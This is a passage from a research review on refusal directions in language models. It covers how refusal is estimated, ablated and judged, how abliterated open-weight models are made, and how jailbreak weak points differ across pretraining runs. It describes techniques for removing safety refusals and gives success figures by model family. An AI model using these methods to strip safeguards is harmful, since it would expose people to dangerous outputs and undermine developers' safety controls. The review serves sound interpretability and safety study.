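A search can also end with no usable candidate, as happened in Young's study with the difference-in-means method on Gemma 4 31B. No trial lowered the refusal rate on the development prompts below 98% without changing the model's other predictions by more than thirty times the permitted amount. A method that doesn't rely on an estimated direction did not have the same difficulty, so the failure was due at least partly to the method. Young reports that other researchers blamed similar failures in Gemma 3 on a few channels with extreme values that distort the average. But difference-in-means worked on Gemma 2, which also has such channels, so the cause remains unknown.

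How a researcher records such a case can change the conclusion. If the study drops the model because it has no valid direction, the remaining thirteen models are all successes. If the study counts the model as a failure, the result is thirteen successes out of fourteen, and the lower bound on the success rate falls from 79% to about 70%. The safest course is to report the model, the number of candidates searched and the best result among them.

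### What the contrast prompts have in common

Difference-in-means captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from four safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* contrasts 450 requests from AdvBench, one of those four benchmarks, with 450 from Alpaca. Sets like these differ in topic and wording as well as in whether the model refuses them.

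The choice of harmless prompts can make two models' refusal directions look similar even when the models refuse differently. In a toy example, two models each have three numbers per token, with the same meanings in both. The first number records whether the topic is dangerous. Model A refuses when the second number exceeds 1, and model B refuses when the third does. Harmful prompts average (10, 2, 0) in A and (10, 0, 2) in B, and harmless prompts on everyday topics average (0, 0, 0) in both. The refusal directions are the differences between these averages, (10, 2, 0) in A and (10, 0, 2) in B. Each direction passes the ablation and addition tests in its own model, and their cosine similarity is 0.96, so the models seem to refuse in nearly the same way. But the parts of the directions that cause refusal are at right angles. If the harmless prompts had covered the same dangerous topics without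 asking for anything harmful, they would have averaged (10, 0, 0) in both models, and the directions would have been (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), with a similarity of zero.

Matching the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts may not always solve this problem. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) tested topic matching on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts for each, such as questions about defending networks for the hacking category. Petrov compared this matched set with a set of 400 general instructions. With the general set, removing the extracted directions reduced refusals from all ten test prompts to none at six of the model's layers. With the matched set, the model still refused at least nine of the ten in every test.

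Petrov argues that matching cancels the topic part and leaves a difference about a tenth as long, too short for its removal to affect the model. But standard directional ablation first scales the vector to length one, so its original length doesn't matter. Unless Petrov's code skipped this step, noise is a more plausible cause. When the true difference is small, random variation among the prompts can turn the estimated direction away from it, especially if there are few prompts per category.

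The experiment is also small, so a model that refuses none of ten prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to 26%. Petrov leaves open whether the result extends to larger models or ordinary transformers. The Qwen model replaces most of its attention layers with a mechanism that needs less computation. Son and colleagues did find consistent safety directions using closely matched prompts, but their evidence didn't come from removing those directions.

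The experiment shows that similarity between directions can be a poor guide to their effects. Petrov compared the extracted directions with the activation differences between eighteen refused prompts and eighteen answered prompts on the same topics. The direction from the general baseline captured 68.9% of these differences on average, and the direction from a version of the matched baseline captured 60.2%. Although the directions differed only modestly on this measure, their effects on behaviour differed completely.

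Researchers can run both kinds of baseline in every model and check whether the conclusion holds with each. They can also label prompts by what each model did instead of by dataset. *Question, Then Affirm* does this by averaging separately over the prompts that the model refused and those that it answered. With dataset labels, a model that answers a third of the "harmful" prompts has many answered prompts in its refusal average, while a stricter model has almost none.

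The choice of test prompts can also mislead. In Young's Gemma pair, the newer model kept more refusal after direction-based edits on the full test set, but the result reversed on the public benchmarks alone. The newer model's advantage on the full set came from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The wording of prompts matters too. AdvBench phrases every request as a command, as Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. When they rephrased their own commands as questions, compliance fell by 13 points in Mistral 7B and rose by 2 in GPT-4o. A benchmark that uses only one phrasing will therefore favour some models over others.

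### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Xie and colleagues also tested the judges. They labelled about 7,000 model replies by hand as refusals or compliance and compared automatic judges with the human labels on 4,400 of them. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share that chance would produce. The correction matters because about 70% of the replies were refusals, so a judge that labelled every reply a refusal would agree with the humans about 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The table's last column converts each kappa into plain agreement, assuming that the judge finds as much compliance overall as the humans did.

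| Judge | Kappa | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.37 | 73% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 | 74% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.53 | 80% |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 0.61 | 83% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.79 | 91% |
| Models of 7B to 8B parameters, fine-tuned on human labels | about 0.81 | 92% |

The thirteen-model study relied mainly on a word list and Llama Guard 2, the two kinds of judge at the top of the table. Llama Guard 2's figure is low partly because it does a different task, labeling replies as safe or unsafe. Judge error of this size can't account for the large drops in refusal in that study, but it could easily create or hide a ten-point difference between two models.

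Errors in labeling refusals distort a comparison most when they affect one model more than another. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on two kinds of refusal, one that opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, and one that gave only the reasons. With Llama-3.3 70B as the judge, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 2% of AdvBench requests after either kind of training. But a typical refusal from the version trained only on reasons warns that the act is illegal and dangerous, without any phrase like "I'm sorry". A word list would probably label most such replies as compliance, creating a large apparent difference between two versions that refuse equally often.

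An average can hide errors of this kind. Young found that counts from a word list matched WildGuard's when averaged across the edited models, but the two differed by a mean of seven points on individual models. The choice of classifier can also bias a comparison. Ai2 develops both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and OLMo's training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset that trained WildGuard. Young therefore scored the replies again with Qwen3Guard, from the developer of the Qwen models. The difference between the two OLMo releases fell from 36.9 to 32.3 points, so the finding held. Neither classifier was checked against human judgments on the edited models' replies, where unusual or broken text may be more common.

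A model used to judge replies can itself refuse. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B to reason step by step before labelling a reply, it often declined to assess harmful text. They counted each refusal as a disagreement, so its kappa fell to −0.51.

Researchers can guard against these problems by having people label a sample of replies from each model. A single pooled sample may hide the fact that a judge works well on one model family and badly on another. Kim and Kim checked their judge against human labels on the subtler task of spotting partial refusals of harmless prompts, and reported a kappa of 0.81.

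### Comparing against random and unrelated directions

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations may disturb its refusals. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this by adding 1,000 random vectors to the activations of Llama-3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and scoring the replies to the 100 JailbreakBench requests. They scaled each vector to the typical length of the activations at that layer, because a vector of the same length can be a large change in one model and a small one in another. Averaged over vectors and requests, Llama-3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 10%. Random vectors had more effect in early and middle layers than in late ones, and the most effective strength varied by model.

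The abstract of the preprint of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random vectors raise compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, but the conference version gives a range of 1% to 13%. The 17% for Llama-3 8B is therefore probably too high, though random vectors increase compliance in both versions.

Ablating one direction raised compliance above 50% in all seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, far more than random vectors did in either version. A random-vector control matters more when the effect is weak. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, the best single direction raised compliance in Llama-3.2 3B to only about 15%. Without a control for that model, it's hard to know whether this reflects a weak refusal direction or general disturbance to the model.

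The control also has to match the intervention. Llama-3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction accounts on average for only about 0.02% of an activation's squared length. Ablating it changes almost nothing, and nearly any meaningful direction will seem to have a large effect by comparison. A fairer control for ablation is a direction that accounts for a similar share of the activations, such as the difference between activations on two harmless topics. For addition, the control vector should have the same length as the vector being tested and be added at the same layer.

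Directions for unrelated traits are a stricter control than random vectors because they have structure that random ones lack. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. If steering with a refusal direction changed compliance by only this much, that would not show that the direction is specific to refusal.

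Selecting the best of many vectors also makes it harder to choose a fair control. In the preprint by Korznikov and colleagues, 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder produced an average compliance of 11% in Llama-3.1 8B, but the most disruptive one, which represented "brand identity", made the model comply with 49 of the 100 requests. A researcher who reports the best of 160 refusal vectors should compare it with the best of 160 control vectors, because the average control is much easier to beat.

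*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) includes a well-matched control. The paper examines why models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions that they refuse in open form. In Llama-3.1 8B, disabling the ten attention heads that contribute most to choosing an answer letter raised the probability of a refusal word from less than 1% to about 5%. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers left it near its starting value. The rise therefore came from those particular heads, not from general damage to the layers.

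### When models start from different refusal rates

Models differ widely in how often they refuse before any intervention. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on their 440 requests. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10%, 27 models complied with 20% to 50%, and eight models complied with more than half. Rates also change between generations from the same developer. Llama 2 70B complied with 12% of the requests, and Llama 3 70B complied with 35%.

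Different starting refusal rates make it unclear how to compare an intervention's effect across models. Suppose ablation lowers refusal from 95% to 15% in model A and from 25% to 0% in model B. A loses 80 points and B loses 25, so A seems to depend more on the ablated direction. But A loses 84% of its refusals while B loses all of them, so by this measure B seems to depend more on it. Both measures are valid, but the loss in points cannot exceed the starting rate, and the proportional loss rests on few prompts when a model rarely refuses. For example, if a model refuses 10 of 100 prompts and ablation removes all ten refusals, the one-sided 95% confidence lower bound on the share of refusals that ablation removes is 74%.

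When the question is whether one model resists an intervention more than another, Young subtracts the difference that existed beforehand:

(new model after − old model after) − (new model before − old model before)

For example, suppose an edit lowers the newer model's refusal rate from 95% to 40% and the older model's from 80% to 25%. The newer model still refuses 15 percentage points more often after the edit, but it also started 15 points higher, so the adjusted difference is zero. Young added this comparison after stating the main hypothesis and calls it exploratory.

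A low refusal rate can also leave too little data. In experiments by Epifantsev and colleagues, Qwen3 8B refused so rarely that the comparison of refused questions used two groups of only 40 and 27. The activations followed the same broad pattern as in Llama-3.1 8B, but more weakly, and the researchers treat the Qwen result as only suggestive. They also read the activations at the last token of the prompt in Qwen and at the fifth from last in Llama, which may account for some of the difference.

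Researchers can make models comparable by using only prompts that all of them refuse. But this leaves out the prompts on which the models disagree, as Son and colleagues' selection did, so a study should also report results on the full set of prompts.

### A checklist for comparing models

Young proposes a minimum standard for studies of edited models, and much of it applies to any comparison of refusal. The checklist below draws on that standard and the cases above.

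1. Count developers and families as well as models, and name the models that the study left out or could not analyse.
2. Choose layers and directions on one set of prompts and test them on another, with at least two runs if the search involves chance.
3. Report the number of candidates in each model and count a failed search as a result.
4. Compare harmful prompts with both general and topic-matched harmless prompts, and record which prompts each model refused.
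5. Take test prompts from more than one source, and give the results for each source separately.
6. Use at least two automatic judges and have people check a sample of each model's replies. Young estimates that labelling 100 replies on which the judges disagree would measure an error rate near 10% to within about six points.
7. Include random and unrelated directions, matched for size, layer, type of intervention and number of candidates.
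8. Give each model's refusal rate before the intervention, and report the loss both in points and as a share of the original refusals.

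## Released models whose refusal was edited out

An abliterated model is an open-weight model that someone edited after its release so that its layers no longer write a refusal direction into the residual stream. The complete form of this edit is equivalent to directional ablation but changes the weights permanently. More than a thousand people and groups have removed refusal from models, by this edit or other means, and published the results. Most presumably wanted a model that would answer more requests. Their work amounts to a natural experiment, because they tried much the same edit on many model families for reasons unrelated to whether refusal lies along one direction.

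*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Some were retrained on data without refusals and provide no evidence about refusal directions. Roughly four-fifths of the models with a known base are built on Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen, and 41% of all the models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. A single automated tool produced 54% of the new originals in early 2026. The number of independent tests is therefore much smaller than 3,471, and much of the evidence comes from repeating a few tests on small models from four families.

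### What success and failure would show

If a direction-based edit makes a model stop refusing, that is evidence that the model's refusals depended on the edited direction, just as a successful ablation would be. The edit doesn't test whether that direction is sufficient to cause refusals, or whether other models have a similar one.

Other kinds of modification provide less evidence. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, could tamper with the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models it tested. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with up to 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. If every kind of modification counts, nearly every model fails,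 so failure doesn't show whether a model has a single refusal direction.

An edit can fail for several reasons. The interesting one is that refusal may not lie along one direction. But the estimated vector may also be wrong, the edit may remove the direction only partly, later layers may compensate for the change, or the editing software may not support the model's architecture.

The model's starting refusal rate matters as well. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested code-writing models of three sizes on two sets of requests. Before any edit, the 7B model refused 5% of one set and 73% of the other, while the 14B model refused every request in both. If an edited 7B model refused 5% of requests, that would be a large drop on the second set but no change on the first.

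### Why published successes are a biased sample

People have little reason to publish an edited model that still refuses. Suppose people edit 100 models and the edit works on 60. If they publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they release 54 successes and 4 failures, so the success rate among published models is 93% instead of 60%. They can also try many versions of an edit on one model and publish only the best.

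The makers don't correct their own figures for this. One group reported that its edited version of Qwen3.8 27B refused none of 100 test prompts. For the 2026 study of release pairs, Young applied the same method to the same model twice, and the edited models refused 59 and 63 of the 100.

Published models may also have faults unrelated to the refusal edit. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that one community-edited model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its prompts. A pilot comparison had paired two models compressed in different ways, and its main finding disappeared once Fafuła corrected the mismatch. A researcher who missed either problem could have blamed the refusal edit for the result.

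*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveyed 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. These models complied far more often than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% of the requests on average. The results confirm that published edits tend to work, but they don't show how often edits fail, because the sample included only models that people had chosen to publish. Studies in which researchers choose the models themselves and report the failures provide better evidence of the failure rate.

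### Sixteen models of similar size

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) covers four editing tools and sixteen chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but reports refusal rates for only eight of the models, all edited with the same tool. In the table, KL divergence measures how much the edit changed the model's predictions of the first word of its replies to harmless prompts. Zero means no change, and Young treats values above 1 as a significant shift.

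| Model | Refusals left, out of 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 2 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 0.210 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 25 | 0.248 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42 | 1.646 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 54 | 1.605 |

Most of the middle rows are too close to tell apart. With 100 prompts, a count of 24 is compatible with a true refusal rate between about 17% and 33%. The highest and lowest counts differ by more than chance, but the cause is unclear. Young suggests that Zephyr may be easy to edit because its developers used only preference optimisation. But Zephyr may have refused few requests before it was edited, because its developers trained it without a specific focus on safety. Young lists these counts without the models' starting rates, which are needed to check this. The counts are also uncertain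 because they rely on a word list to identify refusals. On a separate set of 900 replies, the word list classed 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way. The gap arose mainly because the word list counted many replies as refusals when they answered the request but included a disclaimer.

Young's 2026 study got a different result for Qwen 2.5 7B. Three of its four direction-based edits left the model refusing between 12% and 21% of harmful prompts and changed its other predictions much less. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but together they suggest that the 42 remaining refusals are due in good part to the tool or its search, and not only to how Qwen 2.5 refuses.

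The effect on the models' abilities varied in a similar way. Young compared three models' scores before and after editing. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Both came from Yi-1.5 9B, edited with different tools. The gain is about the size of the benchmark's standard error, but the loss is more than ten times as large. With three models and one run per edit, the study can't show whether removing refusal harms some families' abilities more than others'.

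Fafuła found that removing a refusal direction also changed unrelated behaviour in the Gemma and Qwen families. In a decision task, the edited models from both families bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. But the Gemma model expressed less confidence in its decisions, while the Qwen model expressed more.

Many of the apparent failures in the sixteen-model study were software problems. One tool ran on all sixteen models, and the others ran on eleven, nine and five. The tool that ran on only five depended on a library that didn't support ten of the models, and it couldn't process Falcon-Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The tool never edited those eleven models, so its failures on them aren't evidence that they resist editing or that refusal in most families doesn't lie along one direction.

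### Twenty-four models, from under a billion parameters to a trillion

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (*Not All Refusals Are Equal*, 2026) applied one fixed procedure to 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. The researchers, who work at Cracken AI, wanted a model for authorised offensive security work, so they estimated each refusal direction from cybersecurity prompts alone. Their study therefore measures how models respond to a narrow edit. They used a word list to count refusals on 360 harmful prompts from public benchmarks.

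The effect differed greatly between models. Refusal fell by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and not at all in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. It fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3 14B. Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that susceptibility is specific to the model and doesn't depend on size.

The two Qwen3 models are good evidence that family and generation don't determine the outcome. The claim about size is weaker. Hadetskyi and colleagues sort the 24 models into three classes of susceptibility. Dividing the models into three equal groups by total parameters gives the following counts for each class.

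| Total parameters | High susceptibility | Partial | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion (8 models) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 to 33 billion (8 models) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 70 billion or more (8 models) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Larger models were less susceptible on the whole, although two of the largest, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were highly susceptible. The largest and smallest models also differ in architecture. Six of the eight largest use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, compared with one of the eight smallest. The study therefore shows that size doesn't determine susceptibility, though the two may still be related.

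Hadetskyi and colleagues name safety training and architecture as the best predictors of susceptibility. They report a median drop of about 30 points for models trained with direct preference optimisation, and only 5 to 8 points for those trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. But the training method mostly coincides with the developer in their data. All the GRPO models are Alibaba's Qwen3 models, only Google's models use Google's method, and the two models with an undisclosed method both come from Mistral. Any other feature that Alibaba's models share would therefore predict susceptibility equally well. Qwen3 8B also contradicts the pattern, since it was trained with GRPO but lost 38.9 points.

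Resistance to the topic-specific edit used by Hadetskyi and colleagues did not extend to other edits. Their edit lowered refusal by less than one point in both Mistral models, but direction-based edits in Young's 2026 study lowered it from 73.6% to between 4.0% and 28.5% in a closely related release, Mistral Small 3.2. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from models that resisted their edit, though across all topics at once. They add that a model may resist a topic-specific edit because it is robust, or only because it doesn't represent harmful topics separately enough for the edit to isolate one.

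The effects across topics suggest that refusal has a shared component. Each direction was derived only from cybersecurity prompts, yet refusals of misinformation requests fell the most, by 22.3 points on average, compared with 15.5 for cybercrime. This agrees with the large common component that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found in three models. Kimi K2 was the exception. Its cybercrime refusals fell by 37 points, clearly more than its refusals on any other topic. So the models differ both in how much refusal they lose and in how far one topic can be separated from the rest.

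### Is refusal getting harder to remove?

The developer of an editing method that uses no refusal direction has claimed that direction-based edits work on older models but increasingly fail on the newest ones. This claim favours the developer's own method, so it needs an independent test. Young's 2026 study, whose prompts and selection methods the previous section described, provides one. For each pair of models, the table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures average three kinds of edit, or four in the last pair.

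| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After direction-based edits, minus the starting difference | After the edit that uses no direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | −2.4 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +36.0 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −19.2 | −0.7 |
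| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +0.9 | +14.2 |

The third column of figures is the most relevant to the claim. In the two Qwen pairs, the newer model still refused more often after direction-based edits, mainly because it had refused more often to begin with. In the Mistral pair, refusal fell more in the newer model than in the older one. Only the OLMo pair fits the claim well. Its two models refused equally often before editing, and the newer one refused far more often than the older one after direction-based edits, but not after the other method.

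The figures also depend on chance, because each edit comes from an automated search that makes some random choices. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed in all ten model-and-method combinations, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. For a single method, two models therefore need to differ by about 26 points before the difference clearly exceeds this variation. Only the OLMo increase did so under both of Young's ways of modelling the variation. Young ran the four larger pairs only once. Their average increase after direction-based edits was 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5, which is compatible with newer models being harder to edit, easier to edit or no different.

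Editing can also reduce refusal below the rate that one search reaches. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four refused less than the study's best edit of the same model. For OLMo-3.1, the published edit had a refusal rate of 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for the study's best edit. Published models are a biased sample, as explained above, but that doesn't matter here because a single success shows that the refusals can be removed.

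### Why a newer model might keep its refusals

One explanation for resistance is that newer safety training spreads refusal over more directions or more parts of the network, so removing one direction leaves the rest working. Young lists three other explanations, none of which requires refusal itself to have changed.

**Normalisation layers.** In most transformers, a layer's output goes straight into the residual stream. In the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested, it first passes through a normalisation step that multiplies each number by its own learned factor. This step can restore part of the refusal direction after an edit has removed it from the layer's output. In the toy model from the first section, the unit refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). An edited layer might output (4, −3), which has no component along this direction because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If the normalisation step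 doubles the first number, the output becomes (8, −3), and its component along the refusal direction rises to 2.4.

To measure this effect, Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for it. Refusal fell by a further 4.2 points in Gemma 2, 19.9 in Gemma 4, 3.1 in OLMo-2 and 7.5 in OLMo-3.1, so the leak was real and larger in the newer model of each pair. But normalisation explains little of the OLMo result, because the correction only narrowed the gap between the two OLMo models from 61.4 points to 57.0. In Gemma 4, the correction also lowered scores on five ability benchmarks by an average of 21.4 points, so general damage may account for some of the extra loss of refusal.

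**Contaminated estimates.** A few extreme activation values may distort the difference-in-means. Suppose the true refusal difference is (3, 4, 0), but the third number averages 100 higher on the harmful prompts for an unrelated reason. The estimate is then (3, 4, 100), whose cosine similarity with the true direction is only 0.05, and ablating it barely affects refusal. If this explanation is right, a different method should succeed on the same model. Gemma 4 fits that prediction. It refused 90.1% of harmful prompts after the plain difference-in-means edit, 40.4% after another edit that also removes one direction, and 0.6% after the edit that uses no direction. The comparison with Gemma 2 in the previous section counts against this explanation.

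**Compensation by later layers.** When researchers disable one component of a network, later components sometimes take over part of its work. If a refusal edit leaves some layers unchanged, as Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit did, those layers can write the original direction again. If the edit covers every layer, the model can compensate only along a different direction. Refusal would then seem to have always used two directions, even though the second carried almost no signal before the edit. Comparing activations before and after editing could show whether the second direction was already active or emerged through compensation, but neither study made this comparison.

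One possible explanation is that refusal occupies more directions in newer models, and the OLMo pair provides the best evidence for it. An edit that removes several directions left OLMo-3.1 refusing 41.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 65.0% and 68.3% after the two edits that remove one. In OLMo-2, one of the single-direction edits worked best, leaving the model refusing only 3.6%. However, the edits also differ in other ways. The method that uses no direction changes much more of each weight matrix, so its success on OLMo-3.1 may be due only to the size of the edit.

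Other newer models provide evidence against the explanation as a general rule, because their refusal can still depend mostly on one direction. Removing a single direction lowered refusal from 89.9% to 14.0% in Qwen3.8 27B and from 73.6% to 4.0% in Mistral Small 3.2. Hadetskyi and colleagues argue that refusal in very large models is spread over many layers, because the effect of their edit depended strongly on which layers they changed. But they found the same strong dependence in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so it isn't peculiar to large models.

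Neither study measured how many dimensions refusal occupies in an older and a newer model, which would be the direct test. Young cites an experiment on a 1B OLMo-2 model in which more varied refusal openings went with more dimensions and a weaker effect from ablating a single direction. Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so researchers could check whether the refusals used to train OLMo-3.1 are more varied than those used for OLMo-2.

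## Experiments that vary the training run and the safety training

When two released models refuse differently, it's hard to tell which of their other differences is responsible. Llama-2 and Qwen, for example, differ in pretraining data, design, safety data, training method and default system prompt. Similarities are also hard to interpret, because the developers may have taught refusal in much the same way. Controlled experiments change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed. Researchers have mostly run them on small models, because comparing pretraining runs requires training several models from scratch.

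### A hundred and fifty models with known differences

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether models from separate pretraining runs on the same data have the same weak points after the same safety training. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with one billion parameters. It covers 25 data recipes (pretraining corpora with different sources and filters), with three runs per recipe that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training text. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 chat models.

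Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat refusal. The researchers used WildGuard to judge the replies, calculated each model's compliance rate on each prompt, and correlated these rates between models. A high correlation means that prompts that tend to defeat one model's refusal also tend to defeat the other's.

Twenty replies give a noisy estimate of a compliance rate, so even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore divided each correlation *r* by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's rates agree between two halves of its replies, adjusted to estimate the agreement between full sets of 20. For one pair of models, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

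| What the two models share, besides design and safety training | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, initial weights and data order, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data only | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

The second row comes from a single data recipe, for which the figures in the first and third rows were 0.985 and 0.814. The other three rows had the same order in all 25 recipes. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032.

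Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more from the same seed (second row). Small variations in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic made the runs diverge, and the resulting models were only slightly more alike than models from different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect.

The pretraining data had more effect on how often a model complied than on which prompts got past its refusals. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average compliance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. These shares are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

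These differences matter to anyone who tests a single model. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model, out of 91, still worked best in 67% of comparisons after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. The researchers could also identify a model's pretraining run from its pattern of compliance rates. They matched all 75 models from one round of safety training to the right run, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to do so 98% of the time.

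Several checks support the main result. The gap between the first and third rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and it barely changed when the researchers replaced the safety data in the first stage of post-training. WildGuard missed many refusals, so average compliance was probably about 28%, not the 53% measured with it. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more, by 0.156 compared with 0.203 using WildGuard. All the models have at most a billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

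### The refusal direction in twelve of the models

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues examined whether models with different weak points also refuse in different ways. They studied twelve models from one data recipe, covering three pretraining runs with four rounds of safety training each. As in the thirteen-model study, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each pairing of 16 layers and seven closing tokens, which gave 112 vectors per model.

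At least one vector passed the earlier study's checks in only seven of the twelve models. For the other five, the researchers had to drop the limit on how much ablation may change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Ablation then worked in all twelve, raising compliance with plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. Ablating a random direction, which the researchers tried in three of the models, changed compliance by at most 2.5 percentage points.

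Under stricter criteria, only seven of the twelve models would have counted as having a refusal direction, although all twelve depended on one. The five that would have failed include all four models from the first pretraining run, which suggests that pretraining affects how cleanly refusal separates from a model's other behaviour. This evidence is weak because there were only three pretraining runs.

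The directions were almost identical in models from the same run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between runs they were nearly at right angles, with an average of −0.021, although the runs shared their design, data and safety training. This is to be expected if each run arranges its activation space differently. A rotation map can correct for this, as the next section explains.

Chang and colleagues fitted such a map on activations from separate instructions, then used it to rotate one run's direction before ablating it in a model from another run. On average, this raised compliance by 90% as much as ablating the model's own direction did, and it met the standard they had set in advance in 11 of the 12 models. Ablating the direction without rotating it had almost no effect, and rotating it with a map fitted on mismatched prompts raised compliance by only 4% as much as the model's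 own direction did.

The rotated direction may still differ from the one the second model uses. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one of the model's own candidate vectors achieved only 59% to 79% of the full effect. In three others, rotated directions with a similarity of about 0.5 achieved 90% or more. The fit also depended heavily on the tokens of the chat template, which are the same in every prompt. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a working refusal direction between runs, but they haven't shown that it is the receiving model's own direction.

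### How a shared mechanism can have different weak points

Two models can depend on corresponding refusal directions and still fail on different prompts, because the same prompt can activate the direction more strongly in one model than in the other. In a toy example, models A and B each refuse when a prompt's score along that model's refusal direction exceeds 4.

| Prompt | Score in A | Score in B | Result |
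|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7 | 7 | Both refuse |
| First jailbreak prompt | 3 | 6 | Only A answers |
| Second jailbreak prompt | 6 | 3 | Only B answers |

Ablation makes both models answer everything, and a rotation can turn A's refusal direction into B's. The models refuse in the same way by both tests. But their earlier layers, which convert the words of a prompt into a score, respond differently to the jailbreak prompts.

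Chang and colleagues tested whether the scores explain the different weak points in their own models. While a model M answered a prompt, they set its score to the value that a model O, from a different pretraining run, had on the same prompt, after putting both on a common scale. They then measured how far this moved M's pattern of compliance towards O's:

share of the gap closed = (*r*(M′, O) − *r*(M, O)) / (*r*(M, T) − *r*(M, O))

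Here M′ is the edited model, T is another model from M's own run, and *r* is the corrected correlation. If M and O correlate at 0.82, M and T correlate at 0.984, and the edit raises the correlation with O to 0.90, the share is 0.08 / 0.164, or about 49%. The average over twelve pairings of models was also about 49%, with individual results between 40% and 62%. When the researchers gave M the scores of the wrong prompts, M became less like O.

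A single number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the difference between runs. But the edit worked at a layer in the last fifth of the model, where the score may partly reflect which word the reply will start with. At an earlier layer, which would have been allowed under the thirteen-model study's rules, the same edit closed only 3% of the gap.

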